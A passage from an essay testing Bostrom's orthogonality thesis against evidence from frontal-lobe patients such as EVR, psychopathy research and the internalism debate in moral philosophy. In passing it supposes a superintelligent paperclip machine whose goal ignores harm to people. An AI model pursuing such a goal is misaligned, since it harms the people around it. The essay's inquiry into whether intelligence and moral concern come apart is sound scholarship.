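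Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire. After the first 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, the second group rated each deck, estimated what it paid on average, and said which single deck they would choose for the rest of the game. The group given the original questions reproduced the main 1997 results. In the group given the detailed questionnaire, most players could identify a good deck at the first check, after card 20, and at every later one. They identified the good decks more reliably than they chose them. Excluding one student who seemed to play at random, only one player ever chose well without being able to support the choice with figures, and she could explain what was wrong with the bad decks.

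Uncertainty could also explain the sweating, because the results of the losing decks, A and B, vary more from card to card. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group replied that the sweating in this version might signal something good. That is possible, but players would then need another signal to tell whether sweating meant "good" or "bad", and Maia and McClelland found no evidence of one.

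These results seriously weaken the claim that unconscious feelings guide choices before conscious knowledge does. They weaken the rest of the hypothesis less, because it always allowed for conscious gut feelings. In an exchange with Maia and McClelland (2005), Bechara (2005) pointed out that they had tested no patients and had not measured sweating. He described the hypothesis as an account of whatever comes between what a person knows and what the person does, conscious or not. If healthy players know more than researchers thought, the behavior of a patient who knows which decks are bad and still chooses them needs explaining even more.

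### Difficulty in changing course

The order of the cards suggests one explanation. In deck B, the first nine cards each win $100 and lose nothing, and the tenth brings a loss of $1,250. Anyone who tries the deck early will learn to prefer it and then have to reverse that preference. Maia and McClelland also point out that the original diagnosis, blindness to the future, doesn't fit the rules of the game. Each loss comes immediately after the card that causes it is drawn, so even a player who cared only about the next card would do best with decks C and D.

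Edmund Rolls and colleagues had already found that patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes were bad at unlearning. The patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen for points and to leave another alone. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the patients could say that it had changed, but they kept touching the pattern that now lost them points.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this explanation on the card game. They used the same cards but changed their order so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start. The ventromedial patients then played about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral frontal cortex, which is higher and further to the side, also did badly at the original game, but trouble with unlearning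 did not explain their scores. So a poor score on the Iowa Gambling Task does not by itself show that someone has ventromedial damage. Schneider and Koenigs add that, in a study of 344 people with brain injuries, poor scores were still most strongly linked to ventromedial damage, while failures on general tests of mental control were linked to damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

Trouble with unlearning fits some of EVR's conduct, such as carrying on with one activity when the job called for another. It hardly explains why he would stop sorting to read a document that interested him, or why he couldn't pick a filing system. But both Rolls's group and Fellows and Farah found that the patients who were worst at unlearning also managed worst in daily life, so the impairment measured in the laboratory is probably part of their everyday difficulties.

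### How much of this is lost intelligence

All this assumes that the patients are still as intelligent as they were, and the psychologist John Duncan has questioned that. As *Binet's Error* explains, he was puzzled that damage to the frontal lobes, supposedly the seat of intelligence, often left IQ scores unchanged. His answer was that IQ tests measure both crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has learned, such as vocabulary, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems. The frontal lobes matter much more for fluid intelligence, so a patient might lose a good deal of it while his vocabulary keeps his IQ score up.

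If the patients' difficulties are only a resource artefact caused by reduced fluid intelligence, they should manage their lives no worse than healthy people with equally low fluid intelligence. Roca, Parr and colleagues, including Duncan, made this comparison in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010). They measured fluid intelligence in 44 people with frontal damage and 33 healthy people, using puzzles made of geometrical figures. A reading test that estimates IQ before an injury had put both groups at about 110. On the puzzles, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104. Most clinicians would call a score of 91 normal, but these patients had probably lost about 13 points.

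The patients also made more errors at card sorting and thought of fewer words beginning with a given letter. When Roca and colleagues adjusted for fluid intelligence, neither difference remained statistically significant, although the one for words came close. They then gave a wider set of tests to 21 of the patients and 25 other healthy people. After the adjustment, the patients' disadvantage also disappeared on the Iowa Gambling Task, but it remained on five other tests, including explaining proverbs, noticing when a character in a story says something hurtful by accident, and the Hotel Task.

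Of the five tasks, the Hotel Task most resembles EVR's working day. People get 15 minutes to try some of each of five office jobs, such as compiling bills, sorting coins and proofreading, but not enough time to finish them all. The best plan is to spend three minutes on each job. Healthy people deviated from this by a total of 319 seconds on average, and the patients by 585. A patient who spends eight minutes sorting coins is intelligent enough to work out that each job should get three, and other people with the same fluid intelligence manage their time better.

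The card game result is weaker than it looks, because only 18 patients played it and only three of the 21 in that part of the study had damage mainly in the lower middle region that EVR lost. Roca and colleagues acknowledge that a special difficulty with risky decisions might show up more clearly in patients with ventromedial damage on both sides. The line between the two groups of tests is also unsettled. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients remained clearly worse at thinking of words even after the same kind of adjustment.

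The finding about practical tasks has held up better. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) used three tests: a modified Hotel Task, a test of switching tasks after long delays, and a test of decisions in imagined real-life situations. People with brain damage did much worse than healthy people on all three, and loss of fluid intelligence did not explain the difference. But the injuries that impaired performance were in many different places, and people who did badly on one test did not reliably do badly on the others. Smith and colleagues suspect that there is no special ability for managing everyday life. A complicated task draws on many abilities at once, and an injury to any of them can impair performance. If they are right, "practical competence" is a useful name for what EVR lost, but it does not refer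 to a single thing in the brain.

EVR may have lost some fluid intelligence without anyone noticing. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) mapped which injuries reduce it in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified* reports that the losses were largely confined to people with damage to the right frontal lobe, the side where EVR's damage was worse. But he did well at card sorting, which was closely related to fluid intelligence in Roca's study. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* also cites work by Daniel Tranel and colleagues, who found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on the Wechsler scale's puzzle test. Even if EVR dropped from brilliant to very able, that would not explain what happened to him, because plenty of less able people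 keep their jobs and savings.

### Whether the patients' goals changed

EVR is therefore good evidence that measured intelligence can exist without practical competence. Evidence for the orthogonality thesis, however, would have to show a competent agent with a bad goal. When doctors asked EVR about money, honesty and other people, he gave ordinary answers. He seems to have kept the aims he had before his illness, or at least to have kept professing them, but to have stopped achieving them. Damasio describes an earlier patient with an even wider gap between aims and achievement, a New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Richard Brickner studied in 1932 after surgeons had removed much of his frontal lobes. The stockbroker stayed at home planning his return to work, but never carried out even the simplest of his plans.

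How patients behave when a goal is easy to reach is better evidence of what they want than what they say, and the reordered card game comes close to such a test. When the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients did as well as anyone else. That would be surprising if they had stopped wanting to win, or if they had come to value big wins for their own sake, regardless of losses. The result suggests that they had the same aim as other players and failed when achieving it required them to drop a habit. This evidence is limited, however, because winning play money is a minor goal and the experimenters supplied it.

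Other experiments in Schneider and Koenigs's review suggest the opposite. Ventromedial patients are more willing than healthy people to give up a larger reward later for a smaller one now. When asked to imagine events in their own future, they imagine events closer to the present than healthy people do. Someone who cares less about next year has, in a sense, different goals from someone who cares about it a lot. It is hard to say whether the patients care less about the future or can't picture it vividly enough for it to affect them, and these results fit both explanations.

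Some of the patients may not have settled goals at all. A healthy person who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums will nearly always prefer apples to plums. People with ventromedial damage break this pattern more often when they choose among foods, colours or famous people. In another experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. To have a place on Bostrom's graph, an agent must want some things more than others in a reasonably stable way. No goal, good or bad, explains all the choices of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples.

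Only some of EVR's behavior fits the idea that he had a new goal of doing whatever interested him at the moment, a goal badly specified by the standard of his own considered values. The idea fits the day he spent reading a single document, but not the afternoon he spent trying to choose a filing system. We could assume that choosing a filing system was also what interested him most, but then the goal would only restate what he did.

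### Whether good decisions need feeling

Damasio concluded from these patients that feeling is part of reasoning, which is awkward for the orthogonality thesis. He had grown up believing that sound decisions come from a cool head. EVR had the coolest head he had ever come across, and he had the knowledge, memory and logic usually thought sufficient for rational conduct, yet he could not run his own life. Damasio accepted that strong emotions can also wreck a decision, but argued that too little emotion can be just as harmful.

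An opponent of the thesis can use EVR's case against the common picture of a dangerous superintelligence as a pure reasoner that feels nothing and pursues its goal with perfect efficiency. EVR is about as close to a pure reasoner as medicine has found, and he went bankrupt. If competence depends on feeling, then perhaps an agent cannot lose ordinary human feelings, including concern for others, and stay competent.

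The last step goes further than Damasio's hypothesis does. Somatic markers label options as good or bad according to what has rewarded or hurt that person in the past, and the mechanism doesn't require those rewards to be decent ones. A swindler who enjoys a successful fraud and dreads the police has somatic markers that work very well, and they make him a better swindler. So even if Damasio is entirely right, it follows only that competence requires things to matter to the person, not that the right things must matter.

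The evidence is also mixed on whether the patients make bad decisions because their feelings have faded. Damasio found the two problems together in all twelve of his patients, but one injury can easily damage two neighbouring systems. Research on regret shows how this can happen. In one study, ventromedial patients felt little regret after a bad gamble. A later study found normal regret in ventromedial patients whose damage did not reach the neighbouring area to the side, and reduced regret in people with damage to that area. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the first group's injuries had spread into it. They also describe a study in which ventromedial patients, apparently unlike EVR, responded normally when experimenters tried to change their mood and were, if anything, more prone to negative feelings than other people.

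A more serious version of the objection concerns development, because EVR had grown up with normal feelings. The Iowa group also studied two young adults who had not. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months old. The other, a man of 23, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months old. Both seemed to recover completely and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with well-educated parents, and their siblings turned out well.

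The woman stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and was arrested several times for shoplifting. When she had a baby, she neglected its needs to a dangerous degree. The man lied, often for no apparent reason, ran up large debts, threatened people and sometimes attacked them. He had a child with a casual partner and did nothing to support it. Neither showed guilt, could hold a job or had realistic plans for the future. Their behavior was worse than anything in EVR's history. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 people with similar damage acquired in adulthood, who generally did not steal or attack others and mostly harmed themselves.

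Unlike EVR, the two thought of few solutions to social problems, and when they discussed moral dilemmas they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as is typical of ten-year-olds. Both played the card game badly and did not sweat before risky choices. EVR seems to have kept his moral knowledge because he acquired it before his illness, while these two seem never to have acquired it properly, even though their parents spent years trying to teach them.

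Here poor practical judgment and a lack of concern for others did develop together, as the objection predicts. But the injury may have caused each directly, without either depending on the other. The evidence also comes from only two people, whose injuries differed. The woman's affected both frontal lobes, and the man's only the right. Their general reasoning was also partly impaired. Both had ordinary scores on the main parts of the intelligence test, between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but did very badly at a puzzle that involves planning a series of moves. The woman also made far too many errors at card sorting.

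The patients' behaviour resembled psychopathy in its lack of remorse, but their aggression was impulsive and they were almost childishly bad at hiding what they had done. The argument requires examples of competent people who lack ordinary concern for others. These patients are not such examples, because they had harmful impulses but little ability to pursue anything for long.

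## Intelligence without moral concern: psychopathy

Philosophers' usual example of a competent person without moral concern is the psychopath, who on the standard description reasons normally but does not care whom he hurts. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, writes that psychopaths typically score average or above on intelligence tests and that many are skilled at manipulating others.

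Psychopaths often want ordinary things, such as money for beer. They are not especially sadistic, unlike the psychopaths in popular films, who do evil for its own sake. By the standard of morality, their goals are badly specified because harm to other people does not count against a plan. The paperclip machine's goal has the same omission, and it doesn't involve hostility to people either.

### How clinicians score psychopathy

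Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main features are shallow emotion, lack of guilt and antisocial conduct. Clinicians usually measure it with the revised Psychopathy Checklist, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his institutional files and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items. The usual threshold for a diagnosis is 30 points out of 40, and the average person scores about 4. Fewer than one person in a hundred reaches that threshold, and most who do are men.

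Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes them as follows.

| Facet | Items | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | No remorse or guilt, shallow emotion, no empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
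| Lifestyle | Proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, no realistic long-term goals | 10 |
| Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of a release, many kinds of crime | 10 |

The two remaining items, one of them about promiscuity, add up to 4 more points.

A company director might lie, charm and manipulate, and never feel guilty about anything, yet plan carefully, keep the same job for twenty years and have no criminal record. Even with full marks on the first two facets (16 points) and the two leftover items (4 points), he would have only 20 of the 30 points the checklist requires for psychopathy. To reach 30, a person needs at least 10 of the 20 points for an unstable life and a history of misconduct. Studies of diagnosed psychopaths therefore cover callous people who also live chaotically or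 keep getting into trouble, so these studies cannot easily show what callousness does by itself.

### The brilliant psychopath

Hannibal Lecter, the cultivated murderer of *The Silence of the Lambs*, is the best-known version of the psychopath as criminal genius. The idea has some basis in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), in which the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley included "good intelligence" in a list of 16 characteristics of the disorder. But Cleckley was more interested in what his patients lacked. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, quotes his description of a man of sharp intelligence for whom good, evil, love and horror had no real meaning and no power to move him. Cleckley compared him to a colourblind person, because he could repeat the right words and say he understood, and had no way of finding out that he didn't. One offender in Wonderly's survey talked like this. After telling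 an interviewer how he had kidnapped and raped a woman and cut her throat, he recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship.

Later research has not supported the idea that psychopaths are unusually intelligent. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of −.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy. A person one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would therefore be expected to have an IQ about one point below average. The correlation was −.13 both for antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed more by conduct than by personality, and for conduct disorder, roughly its childhood counterpart.

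Intelligence correlated positively (+.14) with the interpersonal facet of psychopathy, which covers charm and manipulation, and negatively (−.16) with the affective facet, which covers callousness. The lifestyle and antisocial facets also had negative correlations, but these were not statistically significant. Each facet's figure comes from at most a dozen correlations, and results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. The figure for the affective facet also does not isolate callousness, because it does not control for how impulsive or criminal the same people were.

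Including prisoners could be lowering these figures. Hauser and colleagues studied 60 male German offenders with high and low psychopathy scores. The men's average IQ was 85, about what researchers expect in prisons. An earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children, and found no link between psychopathy and intelligence. However, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues checked whether the type of sample or the choice of test explained why studies disagreed, and they got no consistent answer.

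Most of these studies measured intelligence and psychopathy at about the same time, so a low intelligence score could be the result of a life of violence or drug use. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, avoided this problem by using a long-running study of boys from a working-class area of London. The boys took a vocabulary test and a test of visual puzzles when they were 8. Forty years later, interviewers scored 292 of them on a short version of the checklist. Those who had done worse on the childhood tests were slightly more callous, impulsive and antisocial, and their fathers' occupations did not explain the difference. Childhood intelligence was unrelated to charm and manipulativeness, so the study did not replicate the positive link found in the pooled studies. However, few of the men were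 close to qualifying for a diagnosis, and the two childhood tests were short.

The direction of these results gives some support to the idea that intelligence brings kindness, but the correlation is too weak to make clever, callous people rare. If IQ and callousness are both normally distributed and correlate at −.16, about 9% of people two standard deviations above average in callousness would have an IQ over 115, compared with 16% of the whole population.

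EVR had learned to reason before he lost his ordinary feelings, so his case doesn't show whether intelligence can develop without them. Psychopathy provides evidence on this question because its traits appear early. The checklist includes items for trouble in childhood. A psychopath with a normal IQ seems to have acquired his intelligence without ever having had much concern for others.

### Telling moral rules from other rules

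A person can be indifferent to morality because they don't understand it or because they understand it but don't care. Researchers have tried to find out which is true of psychopaths with the moral/conventional task, a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s for small children.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains the procedure. An experimenter describes a short scene to a child, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether the act was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or in another country, and finally why it was wrong. Most children say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it. They usually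 make this distinction by age four. Turiel's teacher Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that children this young see any wrong act simply as one that adults punish, but the results strongly contradicted this.

Scholars disagree about whether the task measures an understanding of morality. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, gives the example of boxers, who waive their right not to be punched. The rule against punching people is a moral rule if anything is, yet boxers can suspend it. The task also works best on playground offences, and nobody knows how people would classify blasphemy or marriage between cousins.

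In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to offenders in secure institutions, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic offenders answered like other adults, but the psychopaths responded the same way to both kinds of transgression. Many philosophers concluded from this result that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts, and they have relied on it ever since.

Blair studied just ten psychopaths, and as Sackris points out, only six of them failed to distinguish moral from conventional offences. Their error was also unexpected. Someone who thinks that all rules are conventions should say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it, but these men insisted that even the conventional offences would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed because they were hoping for release.

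The mistake that Blair's psychopaths made may have nothing to do with psychopathy, because ordinary people evidently make it too when they don't think very hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Royzman and colleagues gave such people a test of whether they stop to question their first intuition. Those who did badly on it were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed that it was all right.

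In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, so that no one could make a good impression by condemning everything. In this version of the test, the offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

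Levy objects that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can accurately describe a village's taboos without believing in them. Knowing that half the acts belong in each category also helps a good deal. Two other results fit Levy's objection. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, and men with high scores on the affective facet of psychopathy did somewhat worse, although the total psychopathy score had no effect. Apparently, a clever offender can work out what other people consider morally wrong, though callousness makes this a little harder. Philosophers disagree about whether his answers are genuine moral judgments.

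Young children do well on the original task, and so do many people with severe cognitive disabilities. According to Wonderly, the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued from this that Blair's psychopaths could not have failed for lack of reasoning ability. Children and psychopaths together seem to show the double dissociation that Shallice required, since the children are better at the moral task and worse at reasoning.

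I would not rely much on this double dissociation, because half of the evidence for it comes from Blair's six men. If psychopaths can distinguish moral from conventional rules, there is no double dissociation in moral knowledge. The children and the offenders may also be doing different things, since intelligence made such a large difference in the forced-choice version. The children do show that it takes very little intelligence to see that hitting differs from wearing pyjamas, so difficulty understanding this is unlikely to explain why psychopaths go wrong in life.

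### Knowing and caring

Other researchers have used moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save them is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people are more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. If that reluctance comes from horror at hurting somebody with one's own hands, psychopaths should feel less of it and push more readily.

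Cima and colleagues (2010) compared psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people on dilemmas of this kind and found much the same pattern of judgments in all three groups. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Research on the subject is mixed, and Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) say it is commonly read as showing a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour.

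Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Their analysis covered dilemmas like the trolley problem and tests of moral reasoning in Kohlberg's tradition, in which people rank the reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife. It did not cover the moral/conventional task. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was .14. It was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for the reasoning tests, though the .10 was not statistically significant. These correlations may be too high, because the average was .18 in published samples and .03 in the seven unpublished ones, although this difference fell just short of significance.

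It is also debatable whether all of this is a deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as a sign of abnormal judgment, as researchers on psychopathy usually do. By that standard, a moral philosopher who holds that we should always save the larger number would also show abnormal judgment.

A separate analysis came closer to measuring concern by using people's reports of what matters to them when they decide whether something is wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether anyone was harmed (r = −.26) and to fairness (r = −.17). They also cared somewhat less about purity and authority, and the correlation for harm was not reliably stronger than the others. Psychopathy was related to these reports at least as strongly as to people's judgments of the dilemmas.

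Larsen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 25 years of research and were more sceptical. They found clinically diagnosed psychopaths "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments, a conclusion Sackris endorses. Sackris's further claim that every attempt to repeat Blair's 1995 result has failed is too strong, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result in children with psychopathic tendencies. Levy also describes a study that used the youth version of the checklist. Its more psychopathic participants could say which offences were moral but could not reliably use the point about authority to distinguish them from other offences. A large gap in psychopaths' moral knowledge now looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

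Sackris also argues that such a gap is impossible. Moral judgments seem to come from the same general processes in the brain as other judgments, with no part of the brain reserved for them, so nobody could lose the ability to make them while his other reasoning stayed intact. This does not follow, because damage to Plaut's network could selectively impair abstract words even though no part of it was reserved for them. In any case, the orthogonality thesis does not require psychopaths to have lost any ability to judge, and a man who judges perfectly well but doesn't care is a better example of it than one who is confused.

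If the difference lies in caring, it should show in how psychopaths respond to other people's suffering. In 1997 Blair and colleagues measured the skin responses of 18 psychopathic offenders to pictures. The psychopaths responded less to crying faces than other men did, but both groups responded equally to pictures of a snake, a shark's mouth and an angry face. EVR, by contrast, no longer felt much about anything. Sackris notes that someone with generally weak emotions should struggle to choose clothes or food, and psychopaths don't. They want things keenly and lose their tempers when someone gets in the way. If Blair's small study is a fair guide, their indifference seems to be mainly to other people.

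Even that indifference may depend on what they are attending to. Hauser and colleagues review experiments in which psychopathic people had to work out what someone else was thinking or feeling. They did about as well as others when told to take that person's point of view, and considerably worse when not told to. Most people take another's point of view without meaning to, while psychopathic people seem able to do it when they have a reason, such as wanting to deceive someone. Dung suggested that a machine could be able to question its goals but have no motive to do so, and this looks like a human case of an ability that goes unused for lack of a motive.

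Researchers in this area ask participants what they think is morally wrong, but they have selected those participants partly for dishonesty, because lying is one of the items on the checklist. No statistical method will fix this problem.

### Plans that fall apart

So far the evidence favours the orthogonality thesis, but it covers only measured intelligence and moral knowledge. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom argue that psychopaths are bad at running their own lives, which would make them poor examples of capable agents.

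Wonderly recounts Hare's description of a psychopath who was on his way to a party and wanted to pick up some beer, but had left his wallet at home. He didn't feel like walking back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and seriously injured the attendant. Kennett and her colleague Steve Matthews call this stupid as well as immoral, because he risked years in prison for a trivial goal and to save himself a walk. Kennett also describes how a psychopath may decide to become a professional athlete and, later the same day, a doctor, without the talent or training for either career or any plan to get the training. She accepts that such people can work out how to get what they want in the next hour, but denies that they have any lasting idea of what they want.

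Maibom stresses that psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their own abilities, and have trouble changing what they do when it starts to turn out badly. Ventromedial patients also have this last problem, and some studies have found that psychopaths perform like them on tests of unlearning. Hauser and colleagues note that psychopaths can also feel regret about a choice but fail to use it to avoid regretting the next one.

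Kennett and Matthews conclude from this that the abilities a person needs to run a life over years also make him responsive to moral claims. He has to step back from his desires, ask whether they give him good reasons to act, and hold himself to the answer. Kennett points out that children develop the ability to reflect in this way at about the same age as they learn to tell moral rules from conventional ones. If she and Matthews are right, an agent that is fully rational and has no moral concern probably does not exist. The psychopath's indifference to others would be another effect of his general failure as an agent, and becoming more competent would also make him more decent.

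This is the resource artefact again, except that the single resource is now self-government instead of puzzle-solving. It is a serious objection to the thesis because it appeals to the kind of competence Bostrom defines. It predicts that people who lose the ability to run their lives will also lose their moral concern, but EVR and the Iowa group's other patients with adult injuries did not generally become predators. One could reply that these patients had learned to care about others before they were injured and kept the habit. Wonderly mentions a further difficulty, that psychopaths' moral failings seem much worse than their failings in practical reason. If both came from a shortage of the same thing, one would expect them to be closer in severity.

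Brain scans give the objection little support. If psychopaths were developmental versions of the ventromedial patients, their scans should show it. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) collected 101 studies that had looked for differences in the middle part of the frontal lobes, including the ventromedial region. Of 1,573 separate tests, 85.4% found no relationship with psychopathy, and the positive findings were scattered across many locations. Larger studies found a relationship slightly more often than smaller ones, so there may be a weak effect, but psychopaths as a group do not have the injury that EVR had.

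### Callousness without the chaos

Kennett and Maibom describe people who are both callous and impulsive, so they cannot tell whether callousness caused the poor planning. The psychopathy checklist makes this problem worse because its items include "impulsivity", "irresponsibility" and "lack of realistic long-term goals". Researchers who select people partly for lacking realistic goals learn very little when they find that those people plan badly. Studying prisoners, as researchers usually do, has a similar effect because callous people who plan well are less likely to end up in prison.

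Studies of intelligence that examine the facets of psychopathy separately suggest that callousness is associated with only slightly lower intelligence. A person one standard deviation above average in callousness would be expected to have an IQ about two and a half points below average, and some of that difference may be due to the impulsiveness that often accompanies callousness. In the pooled studies, charm and manipulativeness were associated with slightly higher intelligence. So was boldness, a mixture of calm and social dominance, with a correlation of .15, although researchers disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy at all. In the forced-choice version of the moral/conventional task, more callous people were worse at distinguishing moral rules from other rules, but a person can be quite successful in life without being good at that.

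None of these results measures practical competence. To measure it, researchers would have to find callous people outside prison and see whether they achieve their goals. Wonderly reports that some psychopaths avoid prosecution and that a few reach positions of wealth and power. People call this "successful" psychopathy, but the term is loose. Deming and colleagues treated "successful" and "unsuccessful" as an improvised grouping and left such comparisons out of their review. A man without a criminal record may be careful, lucky, protected by money, or less callous than the men in prison.

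Many of the people in the pooled studies were students or members of the public, and their results make it doubtful that callous people outside prison are generally less able. In O'Boyle's analysis, which included no prisoners, psychopathy was unrelated to intelligence. Marshall and colleagues found that the link between psychopathy and moral judgment did not depend on whether participants were offenders, students or others. But questionnaires and puzzles that take about an hour can't directly test Kennett's complaint, which is about what happens over years.

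For diagnosed psychopaths, the answer depends on the kind of competence. Many score normally on intelligence tests, and even Kennett allows that they are good at getting what they want in the short term. Their practical competence over longer periods is usually poor. Their reflective competence is harder to assess, because it is difficult to tell whether someone is unable to question their aims or uninterested in doing so.

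Callous people with steady habits matter most for the thesis, but the checklist was not designed to find them. Nothing in this research suggests that such people cannot exist. Callousness and chaotic behaviour are separate facets with different relations to intelligence, and a person can score high on one and low on the other. Such people may be easier to find in history than in the clinic. Shirō Ishii, for example, ran a biological weapons programme, which takes years of planning and the cooperation of many people. However, no clinician scored him on a checklist, and he may have seen his work as a duty to his country, in which case his concern was misdirected rather than absent.

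## Whether a moral judgment must move the person who makes it

Many psychopaths can say which acts are wrong, but this seems to make little difference to what they do. Some philosophers doubt that people like this really think the acts are wrong. Imagine a woman who agrees, after a long argument, that she ought to give money to a famine appeal. When the collecting tin comes round, she passes it on without any reluctance, and she can't see why her friend is surprised. Most of us would suspect that the argument hadn't convinced her.

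If that suspicion is always correct, nobody can sincerely accept that an act is right without wanting to do it at least a little. The orthogonality thesis then seems doubtful, because a machine intelligent enough to discover what is right would acquire a new goal when it did so.

### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings some motivation to act accordingly. Externalists hold that the judgment motivates a person only in combination with something else, such as a desire to do the right thing, which most people have but some may lack.

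The simplest version is strong internalism, which Eggers calls "unconditional" in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*. On this version, anyone who judges an act wrong has at least some motivation not to do it, whatever else is true of them. Self-interest may override that motivation, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* explains. The view therefore allows for a man who invents an excuse to get out of something he thinks he ought to do, but not for an amoralist, someone who knows what morality requires and does not care at all.

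Most internalists now defend something weaker. *Moral Motivation* lists several versions, and different people would count as counterexamples to each.

| Version of internalism | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Moral judgments motivate everyone who makes them | Any amoralist |
| Conditional on normality | They motivate psychologically normal people | A psychologically normal amoralist |
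| Conditional on rationality | They motivate rational people | A rational amoralist |
| Conditional on virtue | They motivate morally virtuous people | A virtuous amoralist, if that makes sense |
| Communal | A community has the concept of a moral judgment only if its members tend to expect motivation to go with moral belief | A community that has the concept without the expectation |

Patients with a brain injury or a personality disorder are not psychologically normal and may not be fully rational, so they are mainly a test of the strong version.

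### The dispute over ventromedial patients

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued that the internalist thesis is either too weak to be interesting or a substantive claim that experience shows to be false. Her evidence was the ventromedial patients, such as EVR, who could still give ordinary answers about how people should behave. She called them "walking counterexamples" because, in her view, they have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments but have no inclination to act accordingly.

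The philosopher Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the patients do not have the moral beliefs they seem to have. He agreed that they make moral judgments without motivation to follow them, that they reason normally about morality, and that they understand moral concepts. But a person can reason well from premises he doesn't believe, as an atheist can work out what follows from a point of Catholic doctrine. Perhaps the patients accept only conditional statements, such as "if enslaving human beings is wrong, then so is selling them".

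Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that nobody can reach a verdict on selling people from that conditional without also accepting that enslaving them is wrong. The patients do reach such verdicts, and theirs are much the same as other people's. Cholbi could call what they accept a "supposition" instead of a belief, but he would then have to explain why frontal lobe damage turns a person's old moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

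Cholbi also argued that conduct and feeling are evidence of what someone believes, and that in these patients they may outweigh what the patients say. Roskies found this argument either circular or harmless to the case against internalism. The patients' indifference shows that they lack the belief if nobody believes an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, but that is the internalist claim in dispute. If people who believe an act is wrong are usually but not always motivated to avoid it, the patients may be exceptions.

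His last argument was that ventromedial patients are bad at interpreting other people's minds. If people use the same ability to know their own beliefs, the patients' reports about themselves are unreliable. But the patients had failed a test of noticing a faux pas, which requires a sense of how a remark will make someone feel. They passed the standard test of whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs.

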